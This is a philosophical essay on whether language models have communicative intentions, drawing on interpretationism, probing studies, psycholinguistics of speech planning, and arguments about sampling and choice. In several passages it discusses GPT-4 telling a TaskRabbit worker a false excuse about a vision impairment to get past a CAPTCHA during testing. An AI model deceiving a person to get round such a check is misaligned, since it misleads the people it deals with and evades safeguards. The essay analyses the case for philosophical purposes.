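A defender of models' intentions can also question whether people meet Grice's standard. According to *The Gricean mentalistic picture of communicative agency*, the tradition assumes that hearers understand an utterance by mindreading, or working out the speaker's mental states. It also separates understanding an utterance from accepting it, which means coming to believe what one has been told or to want to do what one has been asked. If linguistic competence requires all this, a language model seems unlikely to have it. But if the evidence about people doesn't support such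 a demanding picture, critics are holding models to a standard that ordinary speakers don't meet. The defender concludes that once we drop that standard and compare brains and networks on equal terms, we have no good reason to deny that models have communicative intentions.

The argument is useful against anyone who treats communicative intentions as the obvious difference between people and machines, but it gives no evidence that models have them. If people often talk without intentions of Grice's kind, one could equally conclude that language depends less on such intentions than Grice thought, as Stone and Stojnić believe. A defender of the view that models have communicative intentions still needs a less demanding account of those intentions and a reason to think that models satisfy it.

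### When an explanation is good enough

Interpretationism, which goes back to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, is the best-known account of this less demanding sort. As Lederman and Mahowald define it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Nothing else is required, so the system does not need to be conscious or intelligent, or to have a particular neuron for each intention. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures can have such attitudes on this view, so attributing them to a language model is a smaller claim than it may sound.

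We explain what people and animals do by what they think and want, and Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who denies that models have such states must give an equally powerful explanation of what models write. They point to names that models invent, like "Marion Starlight", and conclude that if interpretationism is true, such behaviour is evidence that models have intentions.

Many people will object that we can predict a thing by attributing intentions to it without believing that it has any. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) accepts that it is natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "knows" she is a computer scientist but "thinks" she wrote some paper nobody has heard of. Saying this is easier than describing what the model's weights dispose it to write. But a simple text-only chatbot cannot check whether the pot in front of you is full of water. According to the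 paper, we naturally use the word "belief" to make sense of embodied creatures that change what they do in response to what they find out about the world. Systems that take in images, run programs or control robots come closer to doing this.

Cappelen and Dever reply that people are serious when they say such things about chatbots. Someone who says her lawnmower is feeling uncooperative knows it has no feelings, but people have no widely used way of describing chatbots that avoids words like "answer" and "suggest". Convenience could also explain why no alternative is widely used. Frankish (2023), in *What are Large Language Models Doing?*, finds it implausible that language models have communicative desires, but also implausible that they don't, because treating them as if they did helps us considerably to predict their behavior.

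Interpretationists can at least explain how attributing intentions to GPT-4 differs from calling a lawnmower uncooperative. Calling the lawnmower uncooperative adds nothing to saying that it won't start. But if you assume that GPT-4 wanted to get past the CAPTCHA and believed the worker might refuse to help a robot, you would expect it to make some excuse, though perhaps not the one about eyesight. For an interpretationist, the question is then how well such explanations keep predicting the model's behavior when the circumstances change.

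### Representations and dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein work in the opposite direction to Cappelen and Dever, starting from existing theories of the mind and checking whether language models satisfy them. Nearly all these theories explain beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have each.

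Goldstein and Levinstein are fairly confident that language models have internal representations. Different theories of representation require an internal state to carry information about something, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models satisfy all five conditions, and they use the board game Othello as a case study. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves without telling it the rules or even that there was a board. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to guess from the numbers inside the network whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

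A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers to encode a different board, and its predicted moves changed accordingly. The network also did well on games that began with an opening move missing from its training. Other researchers, however, think that it predicts moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Still, the experiment poses a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that training gives a network only associations between tokens.

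On the theory that Goldstein and Levinstein call representationalism, a system believes that a train is late only if it has an internal state that both represents this and guides its behavior in the right way. They suggest that the network may also need to mark some of its representations as true and use that mark in producing text. Some researchers claim to have found such a mark, but others, including Levinstein, have called the studies flawed. Models have the representations, but it remains unsettled whether these function as beliefs.

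Intentions depend more heavily on dispositions to act, and here too Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They reject the objection that a program that only writes text cannot act, since a person who did nothing but write messages could clearly have beliefs and desires. They find some encouraging evidence in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that one version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers as the proposer when it had already played the responder. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programming tools, are more impressive. They break a large task into parts, write a plan, follow it and revise it when their tests fail. It is natural to call such a plan an intention.

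On the other hand, the user sets the agent's objective, and a typical agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Training, the company's instructions and the user's prompt all influence its behaviour, with no clear order of priority among them. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see its outputs as various means to one goal.

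They sketch two replies. The first is that each session might contain a separate agent, so the one playing chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. The second is that all the sessions might share one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case the variation shows that models don't always say what they believe.

An agent that lasts for only one session could still have communicative intentions, since a person can intend to tell you something without remembering it tomorrow. But when the passenger asks about her train, the same model with the same prompt could produce "delayed" or "on time", depending on a random number. Dividing the model into one agent per session does not explain which answer the agent already meant to give her when the number was drawn. A standing goal of pleasing the user would be the same whichever answer was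 drawn, but it is not a communicative intention, because someone can want to please a person without intending to tell them anything, as when a waiter brings a free dessert.

Goldstein and Levinstein treat the denial that models have communicative intentions as one sceptical claim about the psychology of models, and do not judge it separately. They point out that having a psychology does not guarantee understanding the language one produces. Someone with plenty of beliefs and desires could read French sentences aloud from a phonetic script without knowing any French. So even establishing that a model has beliefs would not settle whether it means anything by its sentences.

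### An author inferred from the text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) proposes more specifically where a network could contain something like a communicative intention. Most of the text that models train on was written by people who had beliefs and desires and formed an intention to communicate something. The model is given only the text, but it can predict the text better if it infers what the writer was like. If a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a good prediction of what follows depends on what else a person who believed this would believe.

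Andreas claims that models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. He claims that these representations then affect what the model writes in the way a person's own intentions affect what the person writes.

Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small language model on them. When he sampled new articles from the model, 31 per cent were consistent with the first kind of author and 33 per cent with the second, while the rest fitted only the authors who believed everything. A simple probe of the network's internal state at the fifth token could identify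 the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for articles by the first kind of author, the model produced propositions from the first set 89 per cent of the time.

Radford and colleagues (2017) found something similar in a model they trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One neuron tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted simplified ratings with 92 per cent accuracy. The model wrote praise when the researchers fixed the neuron at its highest value and complaints when they fixed it at its lowest. Andreas counts the neuron as representing part of a reviewer's communicative intention.

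He asks whether his encyclopedia model as a whole is an agent with communicative intent and answers "Clearly not", because it does not even stick to one set of beliefs from one sample to the next. It can only behave like one of the authors when its internal state is right.

People also represent intentions that they do not have. A speechwriter works out what a minister wants to tell the public and writes every line to convey it, although she may not want to tell the public anything herself. We can distinguish the minister's intention from her own intentions, such as finishing the speech by Friday. A network has no obvious counterpart to these. One could say that the inferred intention must belong to the network, because it controls the text and no other intention competes with it, but one could equally say that the network models an intention that nobody has.

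The order in which beliefs and text appear favours the more cautious reading. Andreas notes that a model starts without commitment to any particular beliefs, and that information about the supposed writer enters the text gradually and at random as the decoder draws each token. If the decoder happens to draw "sentient" after "rutabagas are", the model continues as a writer who believes that, whereas a person normally has the belief before writing it down. Post-training reduces this difference because it makes one kind of writer, the helpful assistant, far more probable than the others before the first word appears. It also weakens Andreas's reason for saying "Clearly not", which was that his model expressed different beliefs from one sample to the next.

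Even so, neither experiment tests for the intention that Grice described. The neuron steers a review towards praise, but the result does not involve a reader, let alone one who recognises what the reviewer is trying to do.

### Borrowed goals

Goldstein and Levinstein's point that users set an agent's objectives leads to an objection that would apply even to a perfectly stable agent. A sub-goal matters only because of the goal it serves. A satnav plans the turns on the way to the airport, but it does not want to reach any of them, because it does not want to go to the airport. Similarly, if a user tells an agent to book a hotel, the agent's plan to email the hotel serves the user's goal. On this argument, however many steps the plan has, none of them counts as the agent's own intention unless the agent has some goal that it did not get from someone else.

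Employees also pursue other people's goals, and nobody doubts that they have intentions. A clerk who emails a hotel because her manager asked her to intends to ask for a room. The objector can answer that she has her own reasons for doing what the manager says, such as keeping her job. A chatbot's closest equivalent would be a goal that came from post-training, perhaps pleasing the user. Engineers put it there, but our own basic desires came from evolution and upbringing, so an outside source cannot be enough to disqualify a goal. Whether the agent keeps the goal when circumstances change seems more relevant, and Goldstein and Levinstein found that kind of stability to be in doubt.

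The objection is also hard to apply to GPT-4's message to the worker on TaskRabbit. Getting past the CAPTCHA was part of a test run by people, but the testers did not write the excuse about a vision impairment, and there is no sign that they wanted the worker to believe it. If anyone intended the worker to believe it, that intention did not come from the testers. The objector has to say that there was no such intention behind the reply, and that GPT-4 gave the worker a false excuse without trying to mislead anybody.

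## Whether human speakers fix a proposition before choosing their words

Several arguments that language models don't mean or intend anything assume that people, unlike models, know what they are going to say before they choose the words. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, Sita remembers which train goes to New York University and then finds words for it, while a model samples its directions one token at a time. Psychologists have tested this assumption about people for decades, mainly by timing them as they name pictures or describe scenes and by collecting their slips of the tongue. They have found that it holds for part of what a speaker says, and that how much depends on the task and how rushed the speaker is.

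### From message to sound

Willem Levelt's book *Speaking* (1989) gave psychologists most of the terms they still use for this process. *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) describes in detail how a speaker gets from an idea to a single spoken word.

Suppose a station employee sees that the 9.15 has not arrived and wants to tell a passenger. On the standard account, she first prepares a message that represents the train and its state but has no English words or word order. She also has to choose how to think of each thing in the message. For example, she could accurately think of the train as the 9.15, the London train or the passenger's train. Levelt calls this step perspective taking, and it produces a lexical concept, meaning a concept for which she has a word.

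The active concepts then pass activation to entries called lemmas in the speaker's mental lexicon. A lemma records a word's grammar but not its sound. During lexical selection, the lemmas of related words compete until one wins. Grammatical encoding gives each selected word a role, such as subject, and puts the words in order. The speaker then retrieves the words' sounds, groups them into syllables and says them. She monitors her speech before and after it becomes audible, and can stop to correct it.

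In fluent conversation people produce two or three words a second, and they can start to name a clear picture within 600 milliseconds of seeing it. Levelt (1993) estimates an educated adult's speaking vocabulary at about 30,000 words, though he says the figure could be wrong by a factor of two.

The message in this account is not quite a proposition. "The train is late" and "The train is delayed" express nearly the same proposition, but if the employee is thinking of a cause, the concept behind "delayed" may already be more active than the one behind "late". Some of what looks like choosing words therefore happens while she is still preparing the content.

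Gordon (1999), in *Naming versus referring in the selection of words*, objects that the theory explains how people select isolated words but does not extend naturally to connected talk, especially pronouns. If the employee has just mentioned the 9.15, she will probably call it "it" the next time. She is thinking of the same train, so the pronoun must depend on the state of the conversation as well as on the concept. Picture-naming experiments are also limited as evidence because the picture supplies the content before the speaker looks for words. They show how people find words for content they are given, but not how often people have content ready when none is supplied.

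### Luce's ratio and softmax

Levelt, in *A Theory of Lexical Access in Speech Production*, describes the competition between lemmas with a rule that he takes from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Within a very short interval, the probability that a lemma wins is its share of the total activation:

pᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ

Suppose that "late", "delayed" and "on" have activations of 1.944, 1.166 and 1, the exponentials of their scores in the earlier example. Their shares of the total are then the probabilities that softmax gave them at temperature 1. The match is general. For any positive activations, let zᵢ = T ln aᵢ. Then exp(zᵢ / T) = aᵢ, and substituting this into Luce's ratio gives

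pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

which is the softmax function. A language model's score, divided by the temperature, therefore corresponds to the logarithm of an activation.

The two rules also give the same result when the set of candidates changes. With these activations, the odds of "late" against "delayed" are about five to three under both rules, and they stay the same if "on" is removed.

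One can write any list of positive probabilities as shares of a total or as exponentials, so one can infer little from the formula about the process that supplies the numbers. Levelt also uses the ratio for a different purpose, to predict how long people take to find a word. The ratio is the probability that a word is selected in the next time interval if no word has been selected yet. If a word's share stayed at one half, selection would take two intervals on average, and at one quarter it would take four. In the 1999 theory, a further check ensures that the selected lemma belongs to the concept the speaker wanted, so a strong competitor mostly delays selection.

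The more important difference is which words compete. When the employee knows that the 9.15 has not arrived, her message activates "late" and "delayed" and gives little support to "on time". When the language model samples a word, "on" competes directly with "late" and "delayed". According to the standard theory of speech, people also select words by weighted chance, so selecting words this way does not rule out having something to say. But softmax does not supply the message that Levelt's speaker has before the competition starts.

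### Slips and missing words

People sometimes know what they want to say but cannot retrieve the word. A film enthusiast asked who directed *Pink Flamingos* may be certain that she knows the name but be unable to produce it. People in this tip-of-the-tongue state can sometimes report the first sound or the number of syllables. Italian speakers who cannot find a noun usually know its grammatical gender, for example that the word for "pen" takes "la" rather than "il". A hint about the word's sound helps them much more than further information about its meaning. They seem to have retrieved the concept and the lemma and to lack only the sounds.

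Speakers can make errors in choosing a word or in producing its sounds. Someone who says "couch" for "chair" has chosen a word with a related meaning and pronounced it correctly, while someone who says "bear" for "chair" has chosen the right word but got its sounds wrong. Stone and Stojnić's example of "tennis bat" for "tennis racket" is an error in word choice. It is good evidence that the speaker had something in mind, since otherwise "bat" would not have been a mistake.

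Speakers rarely select the wrong word. Levelt reports a count by Garnham and colleagues, who found 86 errors of lexical selection and 105 other slips in 200,000 words of recorded speech. At two or three words a second, that is one wrongly selected word roughly every thirteen to nineteen minutes of continuous talk. A process of weighted competition can evidently be very reliable when a clear message determines the weights.

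Other slips show that speakers look ahead. Fernanda Ferreira (1993) cites "breakfast is the Wheaties of champions", from a speaker attempting a cereal's advertising slogan. "Breakfast" came out three words too early and "Wheaties" took its place, so both words must have been available when the sentence began. In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley had already argued against the idea that each word in a sentence triggers the next. He thought skilled movements follow one another too quickly for people to plan them one at a time.

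None of these examples requires the speaker to have a complete proposition in mind. The film enthusiast is thinking of a particular man, but she may not have decided what else to say about him. In the Wheaties slip, two nouns were ready at the same time, but they came from a slogan the speaker presumably knew by heart. To test whether people complete a thought before they begin a new sentence, an experimenter needs a thought that takes a measurable time to complete.

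### Beginning a sentence before knowing how it ends

Brysbaert and colleagues (1998) asked people to add a one-digit and a two-digit number and say the answer as quickly as possible. French speakers say the equivalent of "twenty-five", while Dutch speakers say "five and twenty". The French speakers were 56 milliseconds faster with 21 + 4 than with 4 + 21, and the Dutch speakers were 51 milliseconds faster with 4 + 21. The difference between the languages disappeared when both groups typed their answers. Apparently people started to speak once they had the part of the answer that their language puts first.

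Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production*, took the idea further with sums of two two-digit numbers, varying the difficulty of the tens column and the ones column separately. Participants gave the sum by itself, at the start of a sentence ("… is the answer"), or at the end ("The answer is …"). A speaker who plans as little as possible should start soonest with "The answer is", because she can say those words while she is still adding. She should also say them more slowly when the addition is hard.

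People took equally long to start all three kinds of utterance. They started later when any part of the sum was hard, but the difficulty did not affect how long the utterance lasted. They had worked out the whole answer before they began speaking, even when it came at the end of the utterance.

In a second experiment the participants had to start speaking before a deadline, and they began much sooner. Hard sums now lengthened the utterance, so people were doing some of the adding while they talked. Hard sums also still delayed the start, even when the sum came at the end of the utterance. According to *Planning to be incremental*, a later study of how people describe scenes, accuracy did not fall under the deadline, which suggests that people in the first experiment had waited a while after they knew the answer. Ferreira and Swets conclude that planning is partly strategic. People can think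 while they speak, and how much they do so depends on what the situation rewards.

A speaker who says "The answer is" before she has finished adding has not yet fixed the proposition her sentence will express, but she knows which question she is answering and will end the sentence with the result of her calculation. Addition is a special case, because there is one right answer and starting to say a wrong one is more embarrassing than a false start in small talk.

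Speakers also plan some levels of a sentence further ahead than others. Antje Meyer (1996) had Dutch speakers produce simple sentences while they heard a distracting word. They started speaking later if the distractor was related in meaning to either the first or the second noun. A distractor that sounded like one of the nouns affected the start time only if it resembled the first. So before speaking, people had selected both nouns but had prepared the sounds of only the first. Eye-movement studies fit this. A speaker who sees a drawing of bees stinging a man takes in what is happening within a few tenths of a second, but still looks at the man for about a second before saying "A man", and then at the bees for about a second before saying "bees".

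Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) point out that results like these often leave open whether people build the message itself piece by piece or only its wording. A speaker who grasps a simple scene at a glance may have the complete message from the start. They look for more direct evidence in experiments where the message changes over time. Someone might say "the triangle, er, the small one" because she noticed a larger triangle only after she began speaking, in which case she has added to the content of her description, not just changed its wording. According to *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning*, researchers have proposed so many units of planning, from the single speech sound to the phrase, that there may be no fixed unit.

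### Saying or leaving out "that"

English speakers can say "The coach knew that you missed practice" or "The coach knew you missed practice". Both sentences express the same proposition, so the choice to include "that" is almost purely a choice of wording.

Victor Ferreira and Gary Dell (2000) found that whether speakers include the optional "that" in sentences like "The coach knew (that) you missed practice" depends on how easily the next words come. They had people read such sentences and later produce them from memory. Without "that", a listener who hears "The coach knew you" may briefly think that the coach was acquainted with you. "The coach knew I" carries no such risk, because the object of "knew" would be "me". Speakers did not use "that" more often where it would have removed the ambiguity. They left it out more often when the subject of the second clause repeated the subject of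 the first, as in "I knew I missed practice", because the repeated word was already active, and "that" filled the time when the next word was slower to come.

Florian Jaeger (2010) studied the same choice in recorded telephone conversations and found that predictability matters too. After "think", a listener can expect a clause like "the train is late", and speakers usually drop "that". After a verb such as "confirm", a clause is less predictable, and speakers use "that" more often. Jaeger measures the information in an event by −log₂ p, where p is its probability in the context. A clause with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and a clause with a probability of one sixteenth carries 4 bits. He proposes that speakers spread information evenly, so they add a word where too much would otherwise arrive at once. This would help listeners, but speakers don't deliberate about it, and most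 are probably unaware that they do it.

The structure of a sentence can also depend on which word is ready first. Kathryn Bock (1986) showed people a word such as "worship" and then a picture of lightning striking a church. They tended to say "The church is being struck by lightning", because the word had brought the idea of a church to mind and so they mentioned it first. Victor Ferreira (1996), in *Is It Better to Give Than to Donate*, tested whether having two possible structures makes speaking harder, as it should if the structures compete. He gave people a beginning like "I gave" and the words "toys" and "children". "Gave" allows either order ("gave the toys to the children", "gave the children the toys"), while "donated" allows only one. People found it easier to build a sentence with "gave", since they could use whichever noun was ready first.

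Many psychologists take a similar view of single words, which is that speakers use the first one that is good enough. If 55 per cent of people call the thing in a picture a couch and 45 per cent call it a sofa, it is unlikely that each of them weighed the alternatives. Chance and recent experience determine much of human wording, but in all these experiments they did so within limits. The word "worship" changed how people described the lightning, but it did not lead them to report that somebody was praying.

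### Words that compete to be said

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett says he thinks the standard account leaves out the hardest part of speaking, which is composing the message. If some part of the mind fully specifies what to say and passes it to the language system to put into English, that part has already done most of what a theory of speaking ought to explain. Dennett denies that anyone has such a part, which he calls the Central Meaner.

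In his alternative, many simple processes run at once. Some produce words and phrases, others carry rough aims, and they compete and combine until a good enough utterance emerges. A phrase can come up first and then combine with an aim it happens to suit. The communicative intention may then result from the process instead of starting it, which would explain why people sometimes discover what they think by hearing what they say. A passenger who is annoyed that the 9.15 is late might have "typical" come to mind, say it, and find that she has accused the railway of always being late, though she had no opinion beforehand about how often its trains are late.

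Defenders of the standard account can point to tip-of-the-tongue states. The film enthusiast rejects the wrong names that occur to her, so she must be comparing them with something other than a name. Dennett could reply that the rejection is just another competing process. Both sides then accept that something other than words limits which words will do, but they disagree about whether it amounts to a complete message before the words start to compete.

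Bock's church example seems to favour the standard account, because an available word changed the form of the sentence but not the event it described. However, the picture had already fixed the event. Most laboratory studies similarly fix the content that Dennett says is open, with good reason, since researchers could not otherwise tell a slip from a change of mind. Dennett's proposal is most plausible for loose conversation, which is the hardest kind of speech to test, and least plausible for speakers like the employee who has looked at the empty platform and wants to pass on one fact.

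### Intentions that nobody would report

Even a speaker with a definite message might lack the intentions that philosophers attribute to her. Stephen Schiffer's "meaning-intention problem" concerns theories on which people mean more than they could tell you. Some philosophers hold, for example, that "I know that the train is late" says something about a standard of knowledge, which is low in conversation and high in a seminar on scepticism. Schiffer objects that no ordinary person, however articulate, would say that she had meant anything about a standard. He finds it just as hard to believe that she could be so badly mistaken about what she was saying. That would be like a sane, alert speaker saying that it was raining in London while thinking she was saying that it was raining in Oxford.

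Schiffer questions the content of what speakers mean, but one can raise a similar doubt about the structure of Grice's intentions. Schiffer's own definition, which he restates in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2017), shows how elaborate they can become. On this definition, roughly, a speaker means p by an utterance if she intends two things to be out in the open between her and her audience. The first is that the utterance has a certain feature, such as a conventional meaning. The second, which the audience is to gather from the first, is that she produced the utterance intending them to have an active belief that p. The driver who flashed her headlights at the unlit car would not have described her intentions this way.

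In the same issue, Jesse Rappaport argues that the problem proves too much, because it assumes that speakers are aware of everything they mean, or at least have a concept of it. People said "This book weighs five pounds" before anybody knew that weight depends on the planet, and what they said was true of the book on Earth. People also say "It's summer" without thinking about the hemisphere. If they can do this, a speaker's failure to report part of what she means does not show that she didn't mean it. The reply is also awkward for Grice's followers, because it suggests that what people say can go beyond what they intend.

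Another reply is that the intentions are tacit, which Rappaport says could mean two things. A tacit intention might be unconscious but still connected with the speaker's other beliefs and desires, or it might be isolated inside the language system, like the grammatical rules that people follow but cannot state. In the second sense, speakers could have intentions about grammatical elements they have never heard of, such as the silent subject that many linguists find in the Spanish "Quiere comer" ("He wants to eat"). But Rappaport thinks this would give up one attraction of Grice's theory, its connection between speaking and general reasoning about other people. Daniel Harris argues in the same issue that such isolated states are not intentions at all.

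For the driver, the first sense is enough, and her behaviour can be evidence for it. If the other motorist takes her signal as permission to go first, she may flash again or point at his headlights. If he has already switched them on, she has no reason to flash. This behaviour makes sense if she wants him to realise that his headlights are off and to see that she is telling him, even if she couldn't describe her intention that way. Elmar Unnsteinsson likewise urges Grice's followers to drop the idea that people have transparent access to their own attitudes.

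Schiffer himself now thinks that Grice's programme fails for another reason. It treats meaning something as a relation between a speaker and a proposition, but nearly everything people say is vague. Someone who says that a train is "a bit late" has no exact number of minutes in mind, and it is hard to name a precise proposition that she meant. Schiffer adds that every rival theory has the same problem.

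### What one can fairly ask of a language model

People would fail several of the tests critics might set for a language model. They often start a sentence without a complete plan, particularly when hurried. Their choice between "couch" and "sofa" depends partly on chance and on which word is easier to retrieve. They do not deliberate about whether to include an optional "that", they cannot list the parts of their communicative intentions, and what they mean may not be one exact proposition. If any of these failings showed that a system had nothing to say, it would show the same about people most of the time.

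At least when passing on a fact, people have content in mind that does not depend on particular words. They still have it when they cannot recall a word. It lets them recognise "bat" as a slip, and it determines which words compete to be said. Ferreira and Swets's participants could begin "The answer is" before they had finished adding, but the number they said depended on the addition.

It is fair to hold a language model to the same standard. The network would need a state that stays much the same across "late" and "delayed", differs for "on time", and affects which words come next. That state need not be complete before the first token. A communicative intention should also affect what the model does when a reader misunderstands, as it does for the driver.

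A human speaker can also fail this standard. Suppose the employee had looked at the same empty platform, but would have said "on time" if one random event in her brain had gone differently. Suppose also that this would not have been a slip of the tongue, and that nothing in her would have made her correct it. We would not credit her with having had anything to tell the passenger about the train.

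## Whether a random draw can be a choice

The random event in the station employee's brain was imaginary, but a decoder that samples really does make a random draw for every token, and Keshet argues that such draws never amount to choices. His argument concerns moral responsibility:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
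3. Agency of this kind is what free will consists in, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include nearly all current language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not morally responsible for their output.

In support of the first premise, Keshet points out that we hold people accountable for deliberately deceiving somebody, but not for hurting somebody during an epileptic seizure. Philosophers use "intentionality", the term in the second premise, to mean being about something, which covers beliefs as well as intentions. To someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought is about a dog, and she is mistaken if there is no dog there. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong,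 the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. The third premise ties free will to acting for reasons and owning one's actions, so a predictable action can still be free.

Keshet supports the fourth premise mainly by describing how language models learn and run. They learn statistical regularities in text, and he agrees with the philosopher John Searle that manipulating symbols by rules is not understanding them. He also says that a model has no unified perspective from which to endorse or disavow what it writes. He argues that randomness "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship", though he grants that getting different replies to the same prompt can look like choosing among alternatives. He says the same of reasoning models, which may write several solutions to a problem and keep the most frequent one. In his view, they do not weigh the solutions as competing reasons.

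Keshet replies to four objections. He tells interpretationists that attributing beliefs and desires to a system helps us predict it but does not show that its states mean anything to it. Interpretationists would deny that the states have to mean anything to the system, so his reply mostly restates the disagreement. Functionalists say that a state is a belief because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs is not enough, but functionalists usually also care about how a system is organised inside.

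Compatibilists say that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, provided it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but denies that models respond to reasons. Yet a chatbot will normally stop recommending the 9.15 train if a passenger says the rail company has cancelled it. Keshet has to say that the chatbot does not respond to the cancellation as a reason, which is harder to test than whether it responds at all. The remaining objection is that models write sophisticated moral arguments. He replies that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, and cannot treat either view as binding. Students in a debating club also argue both sides, but they have opinions of their own afterwards.

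Little of Keshet's argument applies to wording. Nobody has to answer for saying "sofa" instead of "couch", so if every choice had to meet his conditions for moral responsibility, people would rarely choose their words. His argument applies more to assertion, because someone who tells a passenger that the 9.15 is delayed vouches for that claim. But he also points out that variation between runs is no evidence that anything chose between the results, and this does apply to wording.

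### With the randomness switched off

A greedy decoder makes no random draws, so if randomness were what prevented a model from choosing, switching to greedy decoding would be enough to let it choose, which is implausible. Keshet doesn't believe this either. He lists greedy decoding among the sampling strategies and denies that models are agents whichever strategy they use. His remark about indeterminacy is a good answer to someone who mistakes varied output for freedom, but his case against models rests on his claims about intentionality and ownership, and it would be just as strong or weak without sampling.

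In practice, output can still vary at temperature zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that engineers add on purpose from variation in the computer system itself, which can persist without sampling. Conversely, a decoder that samples gives the same output for the same prompt when an engineer fixes the random seed, the random number generator's starting state. It would be odd if a reply counted as chosen only when the engineer had remembered to fix the seed.

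People's brains also seem to select words partly by chance, which is another reason not to treat chance as the obstacle.

### How much the draw decides

The random number contains no information about trains. In the earlier example, 0.61 produced "delayed", but after a different prompt the same number would have produced a different word. The entropy of the network's distribution measures how much it leaves for the draw to decide:

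H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy, measured here in nats, is zero if one token has all the probability and about 10.8 if 50,000 tokens share it equally. For "late", "delayed" and "on" at temperature 1, it is about 1.06, so the network has already given nearly every other token little or no probability before the decoder draws.

After post-training, the draw usually makes even less difference. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's models, at each token of its own chat replies. The median was 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 nats when the model processed ordinary web text. If only two tokens are possible, 0.02 nats means that one of them has a probability of about 99.7 per cent. So for about half of the tokens in these replies, the draw almost always produces the most likely token. But a few uncertain draws can still matter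 a great deal. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when a model works as an agent, a single different token can lead to a different plan, different actions and a different outcome.

Whether an open draw is a problem depends on the options. Suppose a woman likes two restaurants equally and tosses a coin. She has chosen to eat at one of the two, even though the toss that settles which one is not a choice. Now suppose a passenger asks her whether the 9.15 train is on time, and she tosses a coin to decide what to say. She has no information to give him. A draw between "late" and "delayed" is like the restaurant toss, but a draw between "late" and "on time" is like the train toss.

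The comparison is limited because the woman decides to toss the coin, whereas engineers attach the decoder to a language model. Models are also bad at supplying randomness themselves. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that powerful models can turn a random seed they are given into a draw from a requested distribution, but are unreliable at making the draw without one. However, the paper notes that standard reinforcement-learning agents, such as programs that learn to play games, also rely on an external mechanism for sampling.

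### Sampling during training

Keshet says that training does not use sampling. This is true of next-token prediction, in which the network always receives the words that people actually wrote, whatever it would have predicted. It is not true of post-training by reinforcement learning, which works on replies that the model itself has sampled. In the simplest version, the training software changes the network's parameters in proportion to

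(r − b) ∇ ln p(y)

Here y is the sampled reply, p(y) is the probability the model gave it, r is its score, and b is the average score. ∇ ln p(y) is the direction of parameter change that raises ln p(y) fastest. Replies that score above average therefore become more probable and those below average less probable.

The random draws are useful in this procedure because the software would have nothing to compare if the model always wrote the same reply. Random mutation has a similar role in evolution. Although no mutation is a choice, selection preserved the ones that helped animals see, so the eye is not an accident. Similarly, a trained model's probabilities partly reflect how its own earlier replies scored. Keshet's description of a system that has only absorbed regularities in human text is therefore incomplete. But this does not refute his claim about reasons, because a reply can score well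 without the model recognising any reason for giving it.

His mistake may also matter less than it seems. G. and Lindsey tested versions of OLMo-3 from successive stages of training to see whether each had lower entropy when processing its own text than when processing other models' text. They found no such difference after next-token prediction alone. It appeared after the model had learned to imitate example replies, but only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended the difference to other positions, and reinforcement learning increased it. So the model began to process its own text differently before reinforcement learning had trained it on fresh samples of that text.

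### One token per run

Ted Chiang makes a different argument, based on how models run. According to *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*, he notes that a chatbot's reply takes dozens of runs of a program, each producing a single token. His subject is consciousness, but one could argue in the same way that no run says anything, because each ends after a word or part of one.

The essay replies with the example of an animal that makes one movement every second. Nobody would deny that the animal was conscious merely because each computation in its brain produced only one movement. The reply works equally well for speech, since people also produce one sound at a time.

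However, the animal's brain carries its state over from one movement to the next, so the comparison works only if something similar connects the runs of a language model. The text connects them, and so does attention, which lets the network use the lists of numbers it computed at earlier tokens. The software usually stores these lists to save work, but would get essentially the same ones if it computed them again. If the network computed something about the 9.15 while processing the passenger's question, that can still influence the choice between "late" and "delayed" several runs later. But the network receives the drawn token only as input to the next run, just as it receives the passenger's typing.

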